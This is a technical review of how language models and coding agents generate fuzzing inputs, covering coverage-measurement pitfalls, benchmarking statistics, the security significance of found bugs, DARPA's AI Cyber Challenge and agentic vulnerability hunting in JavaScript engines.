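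### Can coding agents make coverage guidance unnecessary?

Vikram and Padhye gave a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 up to an hour per generator. The agent read the source code of a Java library, wrote a generator for its inputs, tested it in two-minute fuzzing runs and revised it. The researchers hoped the generators would be good enough to work without coverage guidance, as Csmith does for C.

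Two of Gentoo's three versions also give the agent a list of important branches in the library's code and show how often its inputs take them. In one version, the agent chooses the branches itself. The other gives each branch *b* a score:

score(*b*) = |*R*(*b*) ∩ *D*(*b*)|

*R*(*b*) is the set of code blocks that a run can reach after taking the branch, and *D*(*b*) is the set it can reach only by taking the branch. The score is the number of blocks in both sets. For example, in the compiler for ChocoPy, a small typed version of Python, a check on the `+` operator has one branch with a score of 10 and another with a score of 40. Only 24 of the 822 inputs that reached the check took the second branch, which requires adding two lists with different element types. The agent can therefore add programs that do this.

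Coverage improved over the first draft in 74% of the runs that used branch information, but the final generators were about as good as those from the plain version. The two versions with branch information cost $12.17 and $12.84 per generator, compared with $7.54 for the plain one.

On six of the seven libraries, the agent's generators from the best version of Gentoo covered 2% to 148% more branches than human-written generators from earlier research. The differences were statistically significant on four libraries. Taking the best of three versions favours Gentoo somewhat, and the study doesn't report how many bugs the generators found.

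Vikram and Padhye ran each generator for three hours with and without Zest to test whether coverage guidance still helped. Zest mutates the random choices a generator makes and keeps those that reach new code. With human-written generators, Zest increased coverage significantly on all seven libraries, by 40% on average. With Gentoo's generators, the average change was between −0.1% and +2.0%, and no library showed a significant improvement.

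The contrast depends heavily on Commons Compress, a library that unpacks BZip2 files. The human-written "generator" for it produces random bytes, which left much room for improvement, and guidance raised coverage by 229%. On the other six libraries, guidance raised coverage by less than 10% on average.

Gentoo's 148% lead was also on Commons Compress, but it is unclear whether the human-written generator it beat was running with Zest. If that generator ran without Zest, random bytes with coverage guidance covered more than the agent's structured files.

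### What a generator leaves out

Zest can only choose among inputs the generator can write, so it could never make the toy database program delete a row. A lack of improvement can therefore mean the generator has run out of useful variation, even if much of the target remains untested.

This seems to have happened with BCEL, a library for reading compiled Java programs. Gentoo's generators covered 54% fewer branches than the human-written one, so there was clearly more code to reach, but coverage guidance did not significantly improve them. The human-written generator used BCEL's own tools to build complete Java class files. The agent wrote the bytes itself, and BCEL often rejected them early, but the agent never switched to the library's tools.

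An agent can also oversimplify a generator's programs to keep them valid. One of Gentoo's ChocoPy generators ended functions with a simple constant of the right type, which kept the programs valid but left out more complicated expressions. In three of five runs on Google's Closure, a JavaScript compiler, the version with branch scores made its generator worse by simplifying the programs so that more of them would compile.

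ELFuzz's generators also lacked some features of the input languages, such as Python's `match` statement. In the tests with artificial bugs, these gaps accounted for 6 of the 16 bugs the generators missed. Randomness or implementation differences explained the other 10.

G²FUZZ is limited partly by the Python libraries it uses. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fuzztruction, which creates unusual files by inserting faults into existing programs that write them. G²FUZZ covered more code on seven of nine programs, but in each of two tests of the archive tool 7-Zip, it found six bugs and Fuzztruction found eight. Zhang and colleagues blame this on the limited features of Python's libraries for zip files.

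A model can later widen the range of inputs a generator produces, as G²FUZZ does when AFL++ stalls. AFL++ can also go beyond that range by changing the finished files, though many of its changes break them. Direct prompting has no fixed range, but it can also keep producing the same kinds of input, as Fuzz4All did.

### Comparisons with direct inputs

The fairest test would have one model write both a generator and direct inputs, with the same target and budget. Zhang and colleagues come closest with a version of G²FUZZ that uses the model for all mutation, without AFL++'s byte-level changes. On nine programs, it covered 60% fewer edges than the full system with GPT-3.5. It cost between $15 and $19 per program, while the full system cost at most 20 cents. Most of its runs tested fewer than 20,000 inputs. This is good evidence for leaving small changes to AFL++, but it doesn't isolate the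 choice between generators and direct inputs.

The compiler experiments don't settle the question either. MetaMut's reusable mutation rules did better than the programs that the model wrote directly in Fuzz4All, but worse than those in FeatureFuzz. The three tools also started from very different material.

ChatAFL is more informative because it combines reusable rules with messages the model writes directly. *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing* (Meng, Mirchev and colleagues, 2024) introduces it as a tool for testing servers that exchange text messages, such as email and video-streaming servers. Before fuzzing starts, GPT-3.5 writes a simple grammar for each type of message, showing which parts must stay the same and which can change. ChatAFL uses this grammar for the whole run, so it doesn't have to call the model for each mutation.

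These grammars were accurate for RTSP, a protocol for controlling video streams. Meng and colleagues requested them 50 times and compared the answers with a reference they had prepared by hand. Every answer matched for nine of the ten message types, but 15 answers left out an optional field in the tenth.

The model also writes some messages directly. It adds missing message types to the starting seeds, and when the search stalls, it reads the exchange with the server so far and writes the next message. Meng and colleagues added these features to the fuzzer AFLNet one at a time and ran each version ten times on six servers, for 24 hours each time. The table shows how much each feature added to branch coverage, in percentage points relative to AFLNet.

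| Server | Grammar | Added seeds | Messages written during stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live555 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.89 |
| ProFTPD | 3.63 | 1.64 | 2.72 |
| PureFTPD | 6.67 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Kamailio | 0.60 | 1.64 | 4.78 |
| Exim | 2.36 | 0.18 | 1.35 |
| forked-daapd | 4.67 | 0.26 | 1.25 |
| Average | 3.04 | 0.82 | 1.95 |

The grammar provided about half of the total gain of 5.81%, and the directly written messages the rest. The order of the steps may favour the grammar, because later steps get credit only for code the grammar had not already reached. In a separate search for new bugs, the full system found nine vulnerabilities and AFLNet found three.

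The grammar helped most on PureFTPD and little on Live555 and Kamailio. Meng and colleagues found that these two servers accept messages with missing or incorrect fields, so there was less to gain from keeping messages well formed. On Kamailio, the messages the model wrote during stalls added eight times as much coverage as the grammar. The model could base these messages on what the server had just sent, which a grammar for individual messages cannot do.

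## How far can the coverage figures be trusted?

Much of the evidence for TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT consists of line counts from coverage.py, a tool that records which lines of Python a program runs. TitanFuzz's full runs covered 21% of the 113,538 lines that Deng and colleagues counted in PyTorch and 40% of the 269,448 they counted in TensorFlow. These are percentages of the Python code, which is only the outer layer of each library.

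### Python lines and compiled code

Qin and colleagues explain that most of a deep-learning library's functionality is in its kernels, which are compiled functions written in languages such as C++. The Python functions that users call mainly pass arguments to these kernels. Coverage.py does not record what happens inside the kernels.

A test with ordinary numbers and a test with NaN values can run exactly the same Python lines, although only the second exposes the `torch.histc` bug that put NaN values in the wrong bin. *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries* (2024), which introduces the fuzzer DLLens, gives a similar example from TensorFlow. The Python code converts an argument called `k` to a tensor, and lower-level compiled code checks whether that tensor has exactly one dimension, but Python line coverage doesn't show the result of that check.

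The measure therefore rises more when a tool calls new functions than when it tries new values in the same function. It may understate what DeepREL achieves, because DeepREL mostly varies the inputs to calls it already has. DeepREL's Python coverage soon levelled off, but its later inputs could still have been reaching new C++ code.

TitanFuzz looks weaker in studies that measure branch coverage. Qin and colleagues report that FlashFuzz's coverage was 101% to 213% higher than that of three earlier tools, including TitanFuzz. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) introduces Centaur, a fuzzer that learns rules for valid inputs. Centaur covered an average of 203 more branches per function than TitanFuzz and 150 more than ACETest, which generates inputs with a constraint solver instead of a language model. If both averages are for the same functions, TitanFuzz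 covered an average of 53 fewer branches per function than ACETest.

None of these gaps is large. The Centaur study measures them with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Centaur's lead over TitanFuzz was 0.14 for PyTorch and 0.16 for TensorFlow, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. The choice of tool may therefore matter much less for individual functions than the totals for whole libraries suggest.

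### Lines that run on import

When a program imports a Python library, Python runs the top-level lines of each file it loads, including the lines that define functions and classes. These lines count as covered for every fuzzer before it has tested anything.

The published results suggest that testing a small share of a library's functions gives most of the coverage that testing all of them would. TitanFuzz covered 17,411 lines with 100 random PyTorch functions, about 6% of the total. That is 73% of the 23,823 lines it covered with all the functions. For TensorFlow, 3% of the functions gave 78% of the full coverage. Muffin called 79 TensorFlow functions and covered 79,283 lines, slightly more than FreeFuzz covered with 581 functions.

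This is an inference, since neither the TitanFuzz paper nor the FuzzGPT paper gives the coverage of a program that only imports the library. Some of the shared lines may belong to common operations such as creating a tensor. Every tool had to import the library, so if the tools' coverage was measured in the same way, importing it cannot cover more lines than the lowest totals, which are FreeFuzz's 15,688 for PyTorch and 78,548 for TensorFlow.

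A floor makes percentage gains look smaller than they are. Suppose tool A covers 16,000 lines and tool B covers 24,000. The table uses invented numbers to show B's percentage lead over A after subtracting floors of different sizes.

| Lines run on import | Lines added by A | Lines added by B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 24,000 | 50% |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 100% |
| 12,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 200% |
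| 15,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 800% |

Measuring TitanFuzz's gain over DeepREL in lines avoids the problem, because B's lead is 8,000 lines in every row. The overall figure of 51% probably understates how much more Python code TitanFuzz's tests reached. The 21% coverage figure for PyTorch, however, overstates the tests' contribution because it includes lines that an empty program would also run.

A floor also makes differences between methods look smaller in percentage terms. Asking ChatGPT for unusual programs raised coverage by at most 3%, which would be 11% if a floor of 15,000 lines were subtracted. TitanFuzz's scoring rule beat the coverage-guided rule by 4.2% on PyTorch, and subtracting the same floor would make its lead 41%. But the subtraction would also magnify random variation, so these larger percentages would not make the results any more certain.

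Researchers could measure how much coverage comes from importing the library alone by running a program that contains only the import statement, which takes seconds. They could also count only the code that runs during the call under test.

### Programs that fail

Programs that end in an exception can still add to coverage. In tests on 100 functions, Deng and colleagues measured coverage with and without such programs. These programs made up about 62% of the unique programs for PyTorch, but including them raised coverage by only 3%, from 17,411 lines to 17,957. For TensorFlow the increase was 2.5%.

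Counting all programs instead of only valid ones changes some conclusions about TitanFuzz's design. Removing the suffix operators reduced PyTorch coverage by 4.0% when only valid programs counted, but by 1.5% when all programs did. The full scoring rule also drops from second place to third when all programs count.

FuzzGPT's totals appear to include failing programs, because Deng and colleagues use error-handling code to explain why Codex covered fewer lines than a smaller model. This matters most for the zero-shot variant, which had the highest PyTorch coverage although 94% of its unique programs were invalid. The main TitanFuzz table does not specify which programs it counts. If it excludes failing programs, part of FuzzGPT's lead comes from the difference in counting, though probably only a small part if TitanFuzz's 3% is any guide.

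There is a good case for counting coverage from programs that fail, since a library should reject bad input without crashing and many real bugs are in the checks that do this. But a program that stops at a misspelled variable name before it calls the library has tested nothing, and the lines run by importing the library still count as covered. Publishing figures with and without the failures, as Deng and colleagues did for the smaller tests, shows readers how much the failures contribute.

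### Unequal budgets

Deng and colleagues ran TitanFuzz on a 64-core machine with four high-end graphics processors. The reported hours do not measure how much computing Codex used on OpenAI's servers. The comparison that gave TitanFuzz and DeepREL one minute per function equalized time but not hardware or cost. In the FuzzGPT paper, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to compare the efficiency of tools that use different models. They limited their design tests to 50 PyTorch functions because of the "huge costs".

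Fuzzers given the same amount of time can run very different numbers of tests. *May the Feedback Be with You!* reports that in 24 hours on PyTorch, the conventional fuzzer NeuRI ran 588,610 tests, TitanFuzz ran 40,721, and FUEL ran about 3,600. A comparison with a fixed number of tests would have favoured FUEL because it ignores how long each test takes. For someone choosing a tool, the most useful comparison would give each one the same money and time.

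Preparation time left out of a comparison can also give a tool an advantage. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers for *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* and found that eight had divided computing resources unequally. In four of these, the new tool had extra time to prepare before timing began. Fine-tuning a model or evolving a generator for 40 hours raises the same problem if the comparison covers only the fuzzing that follows. Results for conventional tools also rarely include the hours that people spend writing a grammar or a generator such as Csmith.

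### Single runs

Fuzzing and language models both involve chance, so one run may give a misleading result. The table shows how many runs some of the main comparisons are based on.

| Comparison | Runs |
|---|---|
| TitanFuzz against DeepREL, all functions | Not given |
| TitanFuzz's design tests, 100 functions | 5 |
| FuzzGPT against TitanFuzz, all functions | Not given |
| FuzzGPT's design tests, 50 functions | 5 |
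| ChatFuzz against AFL++ | Not given |
| FunFuzz against other compiler fuzzers | 3 |
| Fuzz4All, FeatureFuzz and Germinator | 5 |
| SeedAIchemy, LLAMAFUZZ and ChatAFL | 10 |

The best-known coverage gains for TitanFuzz, FuzzGPT and ChatFuzz may come from single runs. The published figures for ChatFuzz also contain inconsistencies.

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) show in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* that comparing two fuzzers on a single run each can point to the wrong winner. They tested AFL and a modified version called AFLFast on `nm`, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program. One AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, while one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs, however, the medians were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast.

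The results also depended on the starting seeds and the length of the run. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in `nm` when it started from an empty file, but 24 when it started from a small set of real files, where AFL found 23. With real files, AFL was ahead after 6 hours and AFLFast was ahead after 24 hours. Klees and colleagues found problems in all 32 evaluations they reviewed, and recommended repeated 24-hour runs with several sets of seeds and a statistical test.

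Many researchers have not followed this advice. Schloegel and colleagues found that 63% of the 150 papers used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. They also point out that a test is useless with too few runs. The usual choice, the Mann-Whitney U test, uses only the order of the results. If two fuzzers are run three times each, there are 20 possible orders, and in two of these, every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other. Such a result therefore has a 10% probability of arising by chance, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With five runs each, the probability falls below 1%.

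Still, chance probably doesn't explain the largest gains. Much of the random variation should cancel out because TitanFuzz's and FuzzGPT's totals combine results from more than a thousand functions. A tool with a 51% lead would probably still lead in a second run, but differences of 1% to 4% between versions of a tool might disappear.

### What the model may have seen in training

PyTorch's and TensorFlow's test suites and bug reports are public on GitHub, so a code model may have seen them in training. OpenAI has not released Codex's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes them.

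Even a zero-shot program may reproduce a test that the model saw in training, which matters for claims about what a model can invent. The model would seem to have reasoned about the function when a developer had written most of the program. Functions added to a library after the model's training ended would provide a cleaner test of what it can invent.

Benchmarks built from old bugs have a similar weakness. Magma's bugs were already public, so a model's training data may include the original reports or the inputs that triggered the bugs. Artificial bugs, such as the 90 that Wang and colleagues used to test ChipFuzzer, avoid this problem if nobody has published them before.

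The overlap matters less in practical use, because a bug that developers confirm as new counts wherever the idea for the test came from. Copied tests are unlikely to inflate the count of new bugs, since developers normally run their own tests before a release. A copied test can even be useful with a different oracle, as with the old programs that exposed two of FuzzGPT's new bugs.

Coverage figures can still be misleading if a model writes tests like those in the library's own test suite, because it will cover a lot of code that developers already test. A better measure would be how much code the model's tests cover that the suite does not. Vaidya and colleagues' compiler experiment comes close to measuring this.

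Dependence on training data also makes results hard to transfer to other targets. *LLMs are All You Need?* (2025) introduces a fuzzer for Mojo, a recent programming language, and argues that existing model-based fuzzers are limited there because they rely on large amounts of existing code. Gao and colleagues had similar trouble with Rust.

### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman ran ten fuzzers on 24 C and C++ programs for *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022). They ran each fuzzer 20 times on every program, for 23 hours each time. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which they reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

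Böhme and colleagues found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the bugs it found, averaging 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. But the fuzzer that covered the most code was often not the one that found the most bugs. When they ranked the fuzzers by each measure, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.50. Even where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs on typically 10% to 20% of the programs.

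These results are compatible because the first correlation is measured over the course of a run, as coverage and the number of bugs found both grow, while the second is measured across different fuzzers after the same amount of time. A tester can't choose between two fuzzers just by knowing that a fuzzer finds more bugs as it covers more code.

A small increase in coverage can also come with many more bugs. In the first 15 minutes, the fuzzers reached most of the branches they would cover in 23 hours. After that, the number of bugs grew much faster than coverage. This fits TitanFuzz's results, in which InCoder's mutations added little coverage but exposed most of the confirmed bugs.

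Other studies found a weaker link. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzzers, mostly found correlations below 0.60 between line coverage and the number of distinct bugs. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (2023) collected 627 real bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow and judged that 257 were of a kind the fuzzers it tested could be expected to find. The fuzzers missed 235 of these.

### The case for coverage

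Bug counts can also mislead. Klees and colleagues found that nine later fixes to the program `cxxfilt` resolved all 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's method had counted as unique. Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully support their claims. One paper was about MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for excessive memory use. MemLock reported many more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs, but when Schloegel's team traced the crashes to their causes, MemLock had found three bugs and AFL four.

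An official vulnerability number (CVE) does not guarantee that a bug is valid. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVE entries that fuzzing papers had claimed, and found that only 43% were valid bugs that developers had fixed or at least acknowledged. Developers had ignored 20%, 11% were invalid, and the rest were not yet public.

*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest defence of coverage. Böhme, a co-author, had assumed in earlier work that a ranking by bugs was a sound standard for judging a ranking by coverage. To test how consistent the bug ranking is with itself, Madadi and colleagues split a benchmark's programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings. They repeated this for up to 10,000 splits. A score of 1 means the two rankings always match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

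| Measure on one half | Measure on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, fuzzers' coverage on half of the programs predicted their bug ranking on the other half better than their bug counts did. On Magma, a benchmark designed for counting bugs, the two predicted it about equally well. Bugs are rare, so a few lucky finds can change a ranking, while coverage gives thousands of data points per program. Noise in the bug counts therefore probably caused part of the disagreement between coverage and bug rankings that Böhme and colleagues found in 2022.

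Coverage has to be measured on several programs before it ranks fuzzers reliably. When Madadi and colleagues compared fuzzer rankings by coverage on one program with those on another, the agreement was only 0.31 on FuzzBench and 0.35 on Magma. It passed 0.7, their threshold for strong agreement, when they compared groups of five programs. TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT have results for two libraries, which is too few to show how they would rank on others. Bug counts would be no better, since the agreement between single programs was 0.07 on FuzzBench and 0.18 on Magma.

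This defence may not fully apply to model-based fuzzers. Madadi and colleagues measured branches in C and C++ programs, and none of their fuzzers used a language model. Most were greybox fuzzers, which tend to run the same code with many different values, whereas a model may write only one program that reaches a given branch. ChipFuzzer's results give reason for caution, because the version guided only by coverage reached far more code than conventional fuzzers but found far fewer of the artificial bugs.

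## What do these tools add to offensive cyber capability?

Several stages lie between a failing input and an attack, and model-written inputs help mainly with the first.

| Stage | What it takes | What model-written inputs contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Failing input | Inputs that reach faulty code, and an oracle that notices the failure | Most of the work |
| Bug | Tracing the failure to its cause, and discarding false alarms and duplicates | An input that reproduces the failure |
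| Vulnerability | Showing that an attacker can supply the input and break a security property | Little |
| Exploit | Turning the fault into a breach despite the system's protections | Nothing directly |
| Attack | Finding victims, delivering the exploit and using the access | Nothing |

People have to examine the failing inputs, which can hold up the rest of this process, so more of them are of little use to someone who has no time to look. Deng and colleagues searched for bugs with only one of FuzzGPT's three main variants because finding and reporting bugs takes so much effort.

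### Bugs with a security label

The TitanFuzz paper describes one of its 53 confirmed bugs, an out-of-bounds read in TensorFlow's `ParallelDynamicStitch`, as a security vulnerability. According to the paper, the developers chose that label because an attacker might be able to exploit a read that raises no exception. The paper doesn't show that anyone could obtain useful data from the read.

FuzzGPT's figure of 11 is larger but harder to interpret, because it combines high-priority bugs with security vulnerabilities. Eight were in TensorFlow and three in PyTorch, but the paper doesn't report how many were vulnerabilities. A high-priority bug may have nothing to do with security. For example, the `torch.histc` bug that TitanFuzz found was high priority but only produced a wrong histogram.

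Google's security team confirmed that one of the 11, a TensorFlow bug in which changing an array also changed its copy, was a vulnerability. Deng and colleagues say the bug makes data manipulation attacks possible, since a program may rely on a copy that someone can still alter through the original. FuzzGPT's new bugs therefore include between 1 and 11 vulnerabilities, and the paper reports no exploit for any of them.

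### Who controls the input?

TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT test libraries with Python programs. Someone who can run their own Python program on a computer can already read files and use the network connection, within the limits of their account. Crashing TensorFlow gives them little more. A crash bug becomes useful to an attacker if they can trigger it without running their own code, for instance by uploading a picture to a service that passes it to a model.

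The same kind of fault can therefore matter a great deal in one target and hardly at all in another.

| Target | Test input | Who normally supplies such input |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch or TensorFlow | Python programs | The people who run the library |
| GCC or Clang | Source code | Usually the developers who will run the compiled program |
| XML parser or mail server | Documents or messages | Often strangers |
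| JavaScript engine in a browser | JavaScript programs | Any website the user visits |
| Processor | Machine code | Any software on the machine, including programs with few privileges |

Browsers are designed to run untrusted code, so a JavaScript engine has to remain safe whatever program it receives. LangFuzz's results on Mozilla's interpreter are therefore more relevant to offensive use than a similar number of crashes in PyTorch would be, although LangFuzz did not use a language model. Processors are also exposed because they enforce the boundaries between programs. A flaw like the one GenHuzz found in CVA6's memory protection can help an attacker who already runs code but lacks the privileges to read someone else's data.

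The libraries' own policies make a similar distinction. TensorFlow's security policy, as of June 2026, describes models as programs and treats running an untrusted model like running untrusted code. It counts memory corruption in a TensorFlow operation as a security issue only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through a harmless, production-grade model. Anyone reporting such a bug must describe an attack scenario and demonstrate an exploit against one of Alphabet's published models. The policy also doesn't count it as a vulnerability if one model brings down a server it shares with others.

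Many of the crashes in the fuzzing papers would not qualify under these rules. The `ParallelDynamicStitch` bug would count only if an attacker could reach it through an ordinary model, which seems unlikely because the function is so rarely used. TensorFlow accepts responsibility for untrusted data in eight formats, including PNG images and CSV tables. But TitanFuzz's crash with a CSV dataset came from a loop in the Python program, and an attacker who could supply only the CSV file would not control that loop.

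The *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 gives the same warning about untrusted models and recommends running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, discusses TensorFlow's warning in a note on a code-injection flaw in Keras, another deep-learning library. Such flaws are common in systems that package data with code, and a user who thinks of a downloaded model as data may not expect it to run code.

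Two entries in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, show how much the source of the input matters. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025) describes a PyTorch function that an attacker can crash, but only from the same machine. Its severity score is 5.5 out of 10, and the entry says that the vulnerability's existence is in doubt and refers to PyTorch's security policy. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), which scores 8.8, describes a flaw that let a malicious file of model weights corrupt memory and possibly run an attacker's code, even when the user loaded the file in a restricted mode. PyTorch's earlier security policy had described that mode as secure as far as the project knew. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

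People regularly download model weights from strangers, so an attacker could plausibly deliver a hostile file this way. TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT write programs that call library functions. They are not designed to test what happens when a user opens a hostile file, so their bug counts are a poor measure of how exposed the libraries' users are.

### The cost of the next vulnerability

An attacker could try to make up for a weak fuzzer by running it on more computers, but Böhme and Falk (2020) found in *Fuzzing* that this soon becomes very expensive. With the same fuzzer and the same amount of time, finding each additional vulnerability multiplies the number of machines needed.

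The reason lies in how rare different bugs are. If each input has a probability *p* of exposing a particular bug, the chance of finding it with *n* inputs is

Q(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

While this chance is small, doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles it, so extra machines are good value for finding a single known bug. But most programs have a few bugs that are easy to find and many that are very rare, and the expected number of bugs found is the sum of Q(*n*) over all of them.

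Suppose the easiest bug in a program takes a million random inputs to find on average, the next takes two million, the one after that four million, and so on. One machine that runs a million inputs a day will find one or two bugs in a day. Each doubling of the number of machines adds roughly one more bug, so 1,024 machines will find about 11 in a day. As the easy bugs run out, finding new ones at a steady rate requires repeatedly doubling the number of machines.

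Böhme and Falk based their result on runs of two greybox fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on nearly 300 programs. They simulated thousands of machines for each program by compressing the time in their recordings. This assumes that machines share every discovery immediately, so real machines would do worse. In 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, every doubling of the machines exposed nearly the same number of additional vulnerabilities. Coverage was less regular. On three of the six programs they tested with AFL, repeated doubling did not produce a steady increase in new seeds. On libxml2, coverage suddenly began to rise faster partway through, perhaps because AFL had found a way past some check on the XML.

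A better input generator can help in two ways. If it makes each input 16 times as likely to trigger every bug, it helps as much as 16 times as many machines would, a useful but modest gain of four more bugs in the example above. The gain can be much larger if the old fuzzer had almost no chance of finding some bugs, for example because only a long, valid program triggers them. No realistic number of machines running the old fuzzer would have exposed those bugs, but a generator that writes such programs may find the first few with little computing power. Cornelius Aschermann, a security researcher whom Böhme and Falk quote, made this point about grammar-based fuzzers, which can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power.

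Model-written inputs belong in this second category when the target is new to fuzzing or its format has no good grammar. Böhme and Falk note that relatively few resources are enough to find most of the vulnerabilities in a target nobody has fuzzed before. A model that can write passable inputs for an obscure format from a short description makes it easier to try many such targets. Such a model makes less difference for a browser engine that large companies have fuzzed for years.

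The result also implies that a defender who searches first and fixes the bugs found is in a strong position. Böhme and Falk imagine Google fuzzing its software on 2.5 million machines for a month and fixing everything it finds. An attacker who then used the same fuzzer on twice as many machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug in a month. With 100 times as many machines, the attacker would find at most five.

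That protection is weaker if the attacker uses a different tool. In the FeatureFuzz experiment, for example, MetaMut found none of the 12 compiler crashes that Fuzz4All found. A language model may therefore be most useful to an attacker as a cheap second fuzzer that finds bugs the first one misses. Defenders can run the same model on the same code before they release it.

### What model-written inputs did in DARPA's competition

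DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had about 143 hours to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java software without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, most of them newly written so that the models could not have seen them in training.

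According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and fixed 43. They also found 18 that the organisers had not planted. To prove a vulnerability, a team had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, such as by crashing it, but did not have to write an exploit. The competition therefore tested only the early stages of an attack.

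In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2026), Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues examined how the systems achieved this. For comparison, they ran conventional fuzzers in parallel on the same software three times, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours on each test program. The table shows which planted vulnerabilities the fuzzers exposed and which additional ones the teams found.

| Planted vulnerabilities | C | Java | Total |
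|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed by conventional fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Conventional fuzzing could have found 32 of the 54 vulnerabilities the teams found. The other 22 are better evidence of what language models add. Java inputs often had to follow stricter rules, such as those of XML, and the default seeds for Java were poorer. Some vulnerabilities could be reached only through a compressed or encoded section of the input, which random mutation almost always breaks but a model can construct after reading the code. Neither method worked well on inputs with several consecutive encryption steps.

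Six of the seven systems used models to write seeds, in each case through Python scripts that produce the inputs. Five systems also used agents that studied the code and tried to write an input that would trigger a particular flaw. Cen Zhang and colleagues credit language models with much of the improvement over fuzzing, but most systems combined so many techniques that the seeds' contribution is hard to isolate.

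BugBuster, from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, comes closest to a test of model-written seeds. It relied on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used models only for supporting tasks such as writing seeds. It was one of six systems that each found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that the conventional fuzzers had missed. It also scored 70.1 points for triggering inputs, second only to the overall winner, Team Atlanta, with 79.6. BugBuster had other advantages, including a collection of existing seeds and extra fuzzers, and technical failures stopped two strong rivals from scoring partway through. Still, its results suggest that a fuzzer with model-written seeds can compete with more elaborate agents.

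In 15 of the 22 cases that went beyond fuzzing, the systems were given a recent code change and told that any planted flaw would be in it. This is a realistic task for a developer who checks each change before release. It is also close to what an attacker does when studying a published fix to find the original flaw, although the competition did not test that.

The competition was cheap by the standards of security research. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' total spending in the final at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real vulnerabilities, and it also covers fixes and cases where several teams found the same flaw. DARPA gives an average of $152 per successful task. At that price, $359,000 would pay for more than 2,300 successes, which is more than the seven teams could have achieved even by solving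 every task, so the $152 figure probably leaves out much of the computing cost.

### From input generators to agents that read code

The tools in the latest security research investigate possible bugs as well as writing inputs. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, whose agents do this for JavaScript engines. Given the report of an old bug, an agent works out the cause and looks for other places in the code that could contain a similar mistake. It then writes and runs a test program to check each idea. AFuzz also records the ideas it has examined so that it doesn't repeat work when two reports are similar.

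FuzzGPT and TransFuzz also start from old bugs, but they search mainly by generating programs and running them. AFuzz selects what to test by reading the engine's source code. Park and Yun argue that this matters for V8, the engine in Google Chrome, because its vulnerabilities are often logic errors that cause no crash until someone exploits them. A fuzzer guided by crashes or new coverage gets no signal that it is close to such a bug.

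In about a month, AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, three of which were duplicates. Four were vulnerabilities that earned $35,000 in rewards, and two received CVE numbers. Using the same set of old V8 bugs, it found 19 more bugs, including one duplicate, in the engines of Firefox and Safari. These are stronger security results than TitanFuzz's or FuzzGPT's, partly because AFuzz's targets run untrusted code. But AFuzz is expensive, and Park and Yun ran out of budget after about 750 of their 3,146 old bugs.

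Google's Big Sleep project also uses agents to look for variations on known bugs, and has found vulnerabilities in the SQLite database and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. Google has not published how Big Sleep works, so outsiders can't tell how much of its success comes from the model. Big Sleep had found one of the old bugs that AFuzz started from. AFuzz used that bug to find a related flaw in a different part of V8, which suggests that even a well-funded search by agents leaves bugs that a later search can find.

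Google also uses models in OSS-Fuzz, its free service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Böhme and Falk report that Google had already found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in other open-source projects by 2020, running conventional fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) credits 26 new vulnerabilities to using models to write fuzz targets, the short programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. The models let the fuzzers test code they hadn't reached before, while ordinary mutation still produced most of the inputs.

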